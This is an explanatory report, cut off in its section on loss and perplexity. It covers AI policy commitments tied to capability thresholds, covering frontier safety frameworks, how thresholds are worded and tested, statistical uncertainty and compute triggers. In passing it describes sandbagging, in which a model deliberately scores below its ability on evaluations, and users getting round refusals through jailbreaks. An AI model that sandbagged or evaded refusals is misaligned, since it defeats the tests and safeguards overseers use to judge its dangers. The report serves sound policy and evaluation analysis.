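# Policy positions that name in advance the AI capabilities that would overturn them

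## What it means to say in advance what would change a policy

A conditional position is a policy position whose author states in advance what would change it. In AI policy, that is usually a capability that a future system turns out to have. For example, a company might announce that it will publish the weights of its models (the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify a model) unless a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company keeps publishing for now, and outsiders know what would make it stop. AI developers have published commitments of this kind since 2023, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since built rules around them.

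The announcement would be hard to hold the company to because it leaves open who tests the model, when they test it, and how much help counts as guiding a novice. A complete version has seven parts, listed here for the open-weights example with invented details.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Present position | The company publishes the weights of every new model. |
| Trigger | A model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. |
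| Operational test | Novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in organism. The model meets the trigger if more than 10 percent of those using it succeed, and they outperform a group without it. |
| Judge | An outside laboratory runs the trial and publishes the result. |
| Response | The company keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own monitored service. |
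| Deadline | The trial finishes before any release, and the response applies from the day of the result. |
| Amendment rule | The company gives 90 days' public notice of any change, with a marked-up copy, and changes nothing while a model is under test. |

When the trigger describes a level of AI ability, as it does here, the usual name for it is a capability threshold.

### What is lost when a part is missing

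Unless the current position is stated, nobody can tell whether the trigger made a difference. A company that has never said what it does with harmless models can withhold or publish a dangerous one and describe either choice as normal practice.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) illustrates the effect of a missing trigger by comparing two model releases from April 2026. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.5 model High, the lower of the two danger levels in its published policy. The model had completed a simulated cyberattack exercise called TLO in 2 of 10 attempts. The rating came with deployment safeguards, a trusted-access programme and a public report of the results. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, enough for a High rating under OpenAI's definition. But Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities, so the result triggered nothing in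 it, and any steps Anthropic took to address the model's hacking ability were voluntary.

A clear trigger can still be too simple for the decision that depends on it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies, for example if people can already get a close substitute for one of them. An author who thinks such facts matter has to include them in the condition.

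An operational test shows whether AI has reached the capability a policy describes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25 percent for how far it had quantified its thresholds. One threshold, for AI that speeds up AI development, was fairly precise, but Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure the speed-up. The company and a critic could then each run their own test and reach opposite answers about whether the threshold had been met.

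Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and in most cases that is the developer. Thresholds differ substantially between developers, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, described the resulting pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, and he felt enormous pressure to find that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he is describing a conflict of interest from the inside, so his account deserves more weight than the same complaint from a rival or a campaigner.

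If a policy's response is vague, reaching its trigger does little to determine what happens next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the published policies of a dozen companies. Meta's policy was not to release a model at the level it called High. Microsoft also had a level called High, but its policy there was further review and mitigations, which could lead to release or almost any other outcome.

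Deadlines apply to testing for a capability as well as to responding to it. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before deployment for a High model and during development for a Critical one, which ties the deadline to a step the company cannot skip. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found terms on when or how often to test in nine of twelve company policies. The other three have no such terms, so there is little basis for calling a test late.

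The amendment rule has to keep a condition from outliving its usefulness without letting its author drop it just before it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommends a mechanism for replacing both the metric and its value. All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates, so the remaining question is how visible those updates are. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments from one version of these policies to the next. Where a developer had published an account of its revision, 64 percent of the material changes could not be fully identified from that account. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated them. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but the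 direction of the results stayed the same when Zhu changed the coder.

### Why anyone writes one

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, restate the dilemma for California in November 2026, by which time some hypothetical risks had become documented incidents.

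A conditional position commits to a policy now but delays most of its burden until a named condition is met. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made the case for such positions to people who wanted regulation to wait for evidence. Waiting is risky because the most convincing evidence of an AI catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. A rule triggered by a dangerous capability also rests on evidence, and until that capability appears, it requires little more of a company than a plan and regular testing. Transformer argued that anyone sincere about evidence-based policy should be able to name the evidence that would change their mind.

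Setting a condition before a capability exists also means setting it before anyone has a finished product that depends on the answer. Once the capability exists, somebody has a launch date and a reason to interpret the result generously. Agreeing on the condition beforehand doesn't remove that reason, but it makes a generous interpretation embarrassing. Karnofsky says he had this embarrassment in mind from the start, expecting companies to work hard to avoid falling short of a standard they had publicly tied to safety.

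He has since made the case against as well, which is that a badly chosen commitment makes it harder to do the right thing later, just as a well-chosen one makes it harder to do the wrong thing. How much an author should bind themselves therefore depends on how well they can foresee the situation, which for AI is often not very well. That is a good argument for a careful amendment rule, but a weaker one for having no condition, since a policy without a condition also rests on an unstated guess about the future.

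### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

The form most companies now use owes a great deal to Karnofsky (2024), *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which gives a full worked example and the formula "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment or development. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, had already asked companies for "if-then" commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete, and Karnofsky had worked on such policies with METR the same year. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which had already adopted a policy of this type.

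His example concerns advice on weapons. Only a small share of people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would increase the number who could succeed. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users find ways around the refusals ("jailbreaks"), and anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

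Karnofsky starts by defining what he calls a tripwire, a model's ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes specify that this person likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. A substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

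If a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting the advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or store the model. Karnofsky writes that in practice this probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

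Testing for the tripwire directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so he proposes a series of substitutes, each easier to run than the last. Volunteers could attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless agent. A human expert could stand in for a future model over chat, to show which steps novices most need help with. Question sets in chemistry and biology are the easiest to run. Answering them is much easier than advising on a real weapon, so a poor score is some evidence that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score is little evidence that the model has reached it. Because the questions are easier than the real task, a developer can also leave a buffer and act when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

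His main argument for the commitment is political. People who expect the capability soon can sign because they expect protections to follow soon, and people who think it will never arrive can sign because they expect to pay only for some testing. The commitment also gives evaluators something definite to measure and companies a reason to hire security staff before they need them.

Karnofsky also listed weaknesses in the scheme. He expected it to need regulation eventually, because voluntary promises will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. It suits discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. Careful developers could also lose ground to careless ones, so he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. The clause addresses a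 real problem, but it adds a second trigger, based on competitors' progress, which the company is again likely to judge for itself.

### Tightening and loosening, predicting and promising

Reaching Karnofsky's tripwire adds restrictions. A trigger can also loosen them, as when a government bans a use of AI until developers show that it meets some standard. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted one system to do both, with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances rapidly and relax if progress slows.

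Whether a trigger would tighten or loosen a policy affects which test result a developer wants. A developer facing a tightening trigger would rather its model did badly, and so has a motive not to draw out the model's full ability, whereas one facing a loosening trigger wants the model to pass. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues stress that current evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. One convincing demonstration can therefore meet a tightening trigger, while a loosening trigger that requires proof of a capability's absence may never be met.

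In many cases, no one has either shown that a capability exists or ruled it out, and the burden of proof decides what happens. Either the policy's author acts unless someone has ruled the capability out, or acts only once someone has shown it. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If its policy had required such evidence, Anthropic would not have strengthened its protections.

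Conditional positions are also easy to confuse with forecasts. A forecast gives a date or probability for a model reaching the threshold, whereas a conditional position is a promise to respond by a deadline if one does. The promise is broken only if a model reaches the threshold and the author doesn't respond in time. Someone who puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent can therefore make the same promise in good faith, which is why *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* values commitments that fix who acts and how without predicting when. However, an author can keep the promise without ever acting by setting the threshold so high that no model reaches it.

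### Conditions that an observation can meet

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would count against it. Similarly, a policy condition needs some possible observation that would count as meeting it. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research once read "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version says only "from historical rates". A measured doubling would have been strong grounds for saying that the original condition had been met, but under the new wording the company can reply that a doubling isn't substantial or that the critic chose the wrong period of history. Karnofsky's 10 percent, six months and $50,000 are specific enough for two people who disagree to check. The observation must also be possible early enough to act on. "Proof that AI has caused mass casualties"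 is observable, but it comes too late to trigger a policy meant to prevent them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of this by calling for developers to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Most of the conditional positions now in force are in frontier safety frameworks, the published documents in which AI developers link capability thresholds to required protections. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write such documents, and the number that had done so more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). Bengio, Clare and colleagues report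 that 12 companies published or updated a framework that year, and Zhu still counted 12 developers in September 2026. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and Ziosi and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have taken similar approaches.

Not every framework has all seven parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and that no standardised outside audit checks whether companies comply.

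## How a capability threshold is worded and tested

A capability threshold starts as a sentence that someone must then turn into a test. Ideally, the sentence specifies who is acting, what the task is, how well they must do it, what their performance is compared with, and how much human help they get. Companies tend to specify some of these and leave the rest to whoever runs the test.

### Five thresholds side by side

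OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon and another for new kinds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The one below, on amateurs and biology, comes from the first version of its framework, published in May 2024. Karnofsky (2024) quotes it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Google DeepMind (2025) has since "sharpened" its definitions, so the current wording may differ.

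A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened target is a system that someone has deliberately secured against attack. Italics in the table mark words that two honest readers could interpret differently.

| Threshold | Who acts | Task | How well | Baseline | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model | Whole operations against "*reasonably hardened* targets", or finding and exploiting "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" | Removes "existing *bottlenecks*" to attacking at scale | Attackers' existing limits, with no date | Little or none, since the model automates the work |
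| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A "*tool-augmented* model" | Zero-day exploits "of *all severity levels*", found in "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems", or "*novel* strategies" for attacking hardened targets | The exploits work, or the attack runs from start to finish | None | "Without human *intervention*" for the exploits, and only a "*high level* desired goal" for the attacks |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "*basic* technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, then use it | The model can "*significantly* help", and the weapon has "*serious potential*" for catastrophe | None stated | People do the work and the model assists |
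| Anthropic, new weapons | A "*well-resourced* team", for example recent PhDs with millions of dollars | Design a new weapon and deploy it | As well as if the team had recruited one of a few hundred "*world-leading* specialists" | The best AI models of 2023 | The team does the work and the model replaces the specialist |
| Google DeepMind, biology, 2024 | "A *non-expert*" | Develop "*known* biothreats" | The model is "*significantly* enabling" | "*Other means*", with no date | The non-expert does the work |

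If a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in an up-to-date web browser and an up-to-date operating system, two readers could reasonably disagree about whether it has met OpenAI's Critical threshold. One might conclude that it has, because these are among the most carefully defended programs in wide use. The other might object that two is not "many", and that "critical systems" means power stations and payment networks. The expert tests in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement that a model called Astra had reached Critical, were of roughly this kind. The readers could also disagree about whether a model acted "without human intervention" if an engineer restarted a run that had stalled.

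A different problem with OpenAI's High threshold is that its grammar is ambiguous. The two automated abilities follow the words "including by", so they could be the only ways to meet the threshold or just examples. If they are examples, a model could also meet it by removing some other bottleneck, such as the shortage of skilled staff to run many attacks at once.

Small changes of wording can matter too. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restated the Critical threshold without "tool-augmented". Read strictly, the shorter version is harder to meet, because a model can do less without tools. OpenAI's plain-language summary in the same announcement mentions "the right tools and access", so the company probably meant no change, but outsiders have to infer that. Constantin (2026) had already reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting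 the whole framework.

The choice of baseline alone can decide whether a model meets a threshold. Suppose 2 percent of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15 percent could with a rival's freely available model, and 18 percent could with a new model. The new model raises the success rate ninefold over the 2021 tools, but by only three percentage points over the rival's model. OpenAI's baseline for its biological threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for its new weapons threshold is the AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline, "other means", had no date, so each competitor's release could raise it and make the threshold harder to meet.

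There is a case for a moving baseline, since withholding a model protects few people if a close substitute is available. But if every company uses one, each can say that its own model adds little to what is already available, and none has to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

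Companies can write more exact thresholds. One way an AI system can meet OpenAI's threshold for critical self-improvement is by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic has a threshold for AI progress running at twice its usual rate, which it defines as making as much progress in one year as the baseline rate would give in two. If a model's effective computing power normally grew ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean about 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic must also find it "plausible" that automated research caused a substantial part of the doubling, so applying the threshold still requires judgement.

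Progress in AI research is unusually easy to measure because a developer can observe its own staff and models. No developer has comparable records of people trying to build weapons. That explains some of the vagueness in the other thresholds, but not the lack of a baseline year or a definition of "many". OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm.

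### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Karnofsky wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* partly because AI companies had published thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them. He proposed six of his own and gave his reasons for choosing them. Each capability had to connect to a plausible way of causing harm, need protections that are difficult to put in place, and be something AI might soon be able to do. It also had to carry either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

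His last criterion was that the description should guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so.

| Karnofsky's tripwire: AI that can | Limit eval | Closest company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, alongside a control group without the model | Anthropic's for known weapons and Google DeepMind's 2024 biology level |
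| Raise several moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | People typical of second-tier programmes attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts | Anthropic's for new weapons, which concerns a well-funded team |
| Make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use AI to try to beat the best known cost per vote changed, with volunteers randomly assigned to AI or traditional methods | Google DeepMind's for harmful manipulation |
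| Raise a moderately resourced state's remote cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber operators attempt very difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to it | The half of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns novel attacks |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws | Researchers who hunt for flaws get early access, and testers measure whether they find more | The half of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns zero-day exploits |
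| Do all the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Models attempt tasks from real AI research jobs, and developers track whether progress speeds up | OpenAI's for self-improvement and Anthropic's for automated research |

Most of Karnofsky's tripwires describe a change in what a person or organisation can achieve, so the natural test is an experiment with people. OpenAI's cyber thresholds instead describe what the model can break into. An experiment with people is closer to the harm the policy is meant to prevent, and a control group provides a baseline, but it is slower and more expensive. Testing a model against a browser may take days, while recruiting people who resemble the staff of a second-tier weapons programme is a substantial project. Karnofsky had a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons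 laboratory asked physicists fresh from their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

Karnofsky's wording has some of the same problems as the companies' texts. "Dramatically" is no more exact than "significantly", and he put his illustrative figures in notes for others to adjust. He was also less sure of some tripwires than others, and thought the case for very high damages was probably weaker for the two cyber ones. Pairing tripwires with tests is a clearer improvement, because a reader who doesn't know what "dramatically" means can at least see what experiment he would run to find out.

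Passing a limit eval wouldn't prove that a model is dangerous, because a controlled test differs from real-world conditions. But a limit eval is, by definition, the hardest practical test. Karnofsky argued that a developer whose model passes one should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Without such a rule, a company could respond to every alarming result by asking for a better test that nobody knows how to run.

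### Proxy tasks and the effort behind a score

Karnofsky's question sets and harmless laboratory exercises are proxy tasks, which stand in for a dangerous task that nobody can safely set. If any dangerous model could do the proxy task, a model's failure at it helps rule out danger. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that the companies' tests were far easier than the thresholds they were used to check. That was adequate while models failed the tests, but he expected that as models improved, the results would show neither that a model was dangerous nor that it was safe.

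Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with the gap by adding an early-warning margin. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It looks more closely at any model that triggers an alert. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. Sometimes that will be right, because a test can turn out easier than its designers thought. But the company would be changing the threshold after seeing the model's score, so it should publish the score and both the original and new thresholds.

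A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. This effort, usually called elicitation, can mean giving a model better tools, writing software that lets it work through a long task in steps, or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Google DeepMind's reason for doing this is that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into assessing them. But for AI research, it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does, so it also uses evidence of how much AI has sped up its own work.

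A model might also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to either find a testing method that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could have scored. METR found that only seven of the twelve company policies it compared address elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90 percent for explaining how its elicitation covers what real attackers could do, and gave Anthropic and Microsoft 75 percent, but five of the twelve companies got zero.

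### When the model stops failing

In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), distinguished two easily confused kinds of test report. In the first, testers give a model harder and harder tasks until it starts to fail, and conclude that its ability stops around there. In the second, they explore what the model can do and describe what they found. Only the first supports a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Painter worried that companies' public reports slip from the first kind into the second, and he wanted outside researchers to check whether the tasks were good stand-ins for the threshold.

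Setting an upper limit on a model's capabilities requires tasks that the model fails, and fewer of these remain. Painter's example was a set of AI research tasks that METR had designed to take skilled people eight hours. By early 2025, language models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Scores on cybersecurity tests have also risen. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. The following year, OpenAI's Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.

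Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A perfect score shows a model's minimum ability but not its limit, and even that minimum is doubtful if the answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried that this may have been the case with ExploitBench, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. New tasks avoid the problem of memorised answers for a while, but experts need time to make them, and chance affects the results more when there are few tasks.

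Painter suggested that companies might eventually need other kinds of triggers, such as records of how people use a model or incident reports. Usage records could be helpful triggers for AI research, where a developer can see how much of the work its models are doing. Incident reports are harder to rely on for catastrophic risks, because they may come too late. He also expected developers to shift from arguing that their models can't do harm to arguing that their controls would prevent it.

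### Expert judgement

As models reach the top of the scale on automatic tests, the outcome depends more on expert judgment. Google DeepMind states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic goes further and says it can't yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe enough. Anthropic acknowledges that two developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

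Experts can see things that a score leaves out. A specialist who watches a model attack a browser can tell a serious new technique from a lucky repetition of an old one, and can change the task when the model finds a shortcut. A fixed list of tests written two years before the model existed would miss both the new technique and the shortcut. But outsiders usually can't rerun an expert's opinion the way they can rerun a benchmark. A company could make that opinion easier to check by writing down beforehand what the experts will look for and publishing any dissent afterwards.

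### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic has used preset capability thresholds for longer than any other developer. When it replaced its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these thresholds had been "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Models had clearly come near some of them, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed them.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it had no strong argument that the risk was either low or high. A large laboratory trial the company supported didn't settle the question. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial finishes.

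In unclear cases Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, as it had in May 2025. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for persuasion, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case to make to others. Anthropic's account warrants some caution because it also served to justify loosening the company's own commitments, but Karnofsky and Painter had each predicted the difficulty it describes.

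A trial from the same month shows how hard it is to remove the ambiguity. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This design is much stronger than a question set because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had more able people, and laboratory work tests the practical skills that written answers leave out.

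However, a trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. Suppose a trial of this size had two equal groups, and 10 percent of people without AI could complete the work. If AI help doubled that to 20 percent, the trial would probably miss the effect. It would have a four-in-five chance of finding an effect only if the rate with AI reached about 28 percent. A doubling would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands, so a trial can be good evidence against a very large effect without ruling out a dangerous one.

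Another limit is that the models were more than half a year old by the time the results came out, and a null result for an older model can't rule out the capability in a newer one. The tasks were also only proxies for making a weapon, and people with more time or a different background might do better on them than the participants did. A company could accurately cite the trial to argue for keeping its safeguards light, or cite these limits to argue for tightening them.

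### Ruling out and ruling in

A wide range of test scores can be inconclusive because a test includes only a sample of the possible tasks. Suppose a policy applies when a model can complete 50 percent of some kind of dangerous task, and the test consists of 40 such tasks. A model that could complete half of all such tasks might get 17 or 23 of these right by luck.

A common way to allow for this is the 95 percent Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the score. The interval includes a true rate *p* if the observed rate is within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*, where *n* is the number of tasks. With a threshold of 50 percent and 40 tasks, the margin is about 15.5 percentage points, or 6.2 tasks, so any score from 14 to 26 is compatible with a true rate exactly at the threshold.

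| Successes out of 40 | Example interval | Conclusion | If the rule is "act unless ruled out" | If the rule is "act only once shown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 13 successes: 20% to 48% | Below the threshold | Don't act | Don't act |
| 14 to 26 | 20 successes: 35% to 65% | Unsettled | Act | Don't act |
| 27 or more | 27 successes: 52% to 80% | Above the threshold | Act | Act |

Two companies could agree on the threshold, the test and the score of 20, yet one would add safeguards and the other would make no changes because they place the burden of proof differently. That difference determines the outcome for every score from 14 to 26, which is almost a third of the possible scores and probably a larger share of the scores people will dispute.

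Both rules lead to mistakes. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent is over the threshold but would score 26 or less about four times in five, so a company that waits for proof would usually fail to act. A model with a true rate of 40 percent is under the threshold but would score 14 or more equally often, so a company that acts on doubt would usually add safeguards it didn't need. Which mistake is worse depends on the response. Adding a filter for dangerous requests is a small enough burden to justify on suspicion alone. Stopping development, which OpenAI requires at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, is a much larger one and gives a company a stronger motive to ask for proof.

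The unsettled range narrows slowly as tasks are added. With 400 tasks, it would run from 181 to 219 successes, or roughly 45 to 55 percent. With 20 tasks, the size of OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench, it would run from 6 to 14. With 10 attempts, it would run from 2 to 8, which includes both GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10 on the TLO cyberattack exercise and Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10. A capability is especially hard to rule out when the threshold is low. If the threshold were 10 percent, as in Karnofsky's example of a novice's chance of success, only zero successes out of 40 would rule the capability out, and it would take 8 to show it.

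The interval accounts only for chance. It is valid only if the 40 tasks are a fair sample of the dangerous ones and success on one doesn't make success on another more likely. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so a model with 13 successes might be capable of 20. Memorised answers raise it, so a model with 27 might have managed only 20 without them. A policy should therefore require checks for both problems before anyone treats either end of the range as settled.

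Developers have sometimes taken precautions without confirming that a model had reached a threshold. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced tighter controls on Astra because the company could not rule out the Critical level. Outsiders can rely on this caution more if the company writes down its rule for uncertain cases before it sees the test results.

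### How many frameworks give a pass mark

The calculation needs a number for the threshold, and few frameworks contain one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, revised in 2026, checks this in detail. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company got a mark from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with quotations and reasons.

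Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, got 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low marks can't be due only to a standard nobody knows how to meet.

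Thresholds are assessed in the part on analysing risks, where even that imaginary company would have scored only 39 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for describing thresholds in words, at 50 percent each. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for thresholds with numbers, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. OpenAI earned some credit for its one-fifth rule on self-improvement.

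The companies did no better on the "then" half of their if-then commitments. None scored above 10 percent for setting measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to get around a model's refusals succeed less than 1 percent of the time. For most of these frameworks, an outsider therefore can't calculate whether a model has met the condition or whether the company's response is good enough.

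The exact scores deserve less weight than the pattern. The researchers reviewed each other's marks and published their reasoning, but choosing between 25 and 50 percent on a criterion still takes judgement. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. They also marked what the documents promise without judging whether a threshold is in the right place, so a company could earn a high mark for a precise threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

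## Compute, training loss and other single-number triggers

A numerical trigger avoids most arguments about words such as "many" and "significantly". It can also give early notice, because a company can work out how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, and can measure how well a model predicts text before teaching it to do any job. But neither number measures danger, so each is useful only while it correlates with the dangerous capability, and developers keep finding ways to build models that weaken that correlation.

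### Training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. For language models, a standard estimate is six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

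That model would fall between the two best-known legal thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Crossing either threshold gives the developer extra duties but doesn't mean that anyone has found the model dangerous.

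Better training methods let a model below a compute threshold match an older one above it. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A level that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach this year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2 × 10²⁵ the year after. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover the first model and miss two equally capable successors.

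Heavier later training has a similar effect. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A smaller model with plenty of well-designed reinforcement learning can outperform a larger one with little, even if the law counts the compute used in both stages. Letting a model work longer on each answer also improves its results without adding to training compute.

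Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this in December 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief science officer thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, even with no limits on its internal research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, but the size of one training run would be a poor guide to the result.

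Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵. At the hypothetical rate of improvement above, a threshold ten times lower would stay useful for about two more years, but it would also cover more models that are far from the frontier.

### Loss and perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number, a model's success at prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the various techniques for building AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He wanted companies to use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

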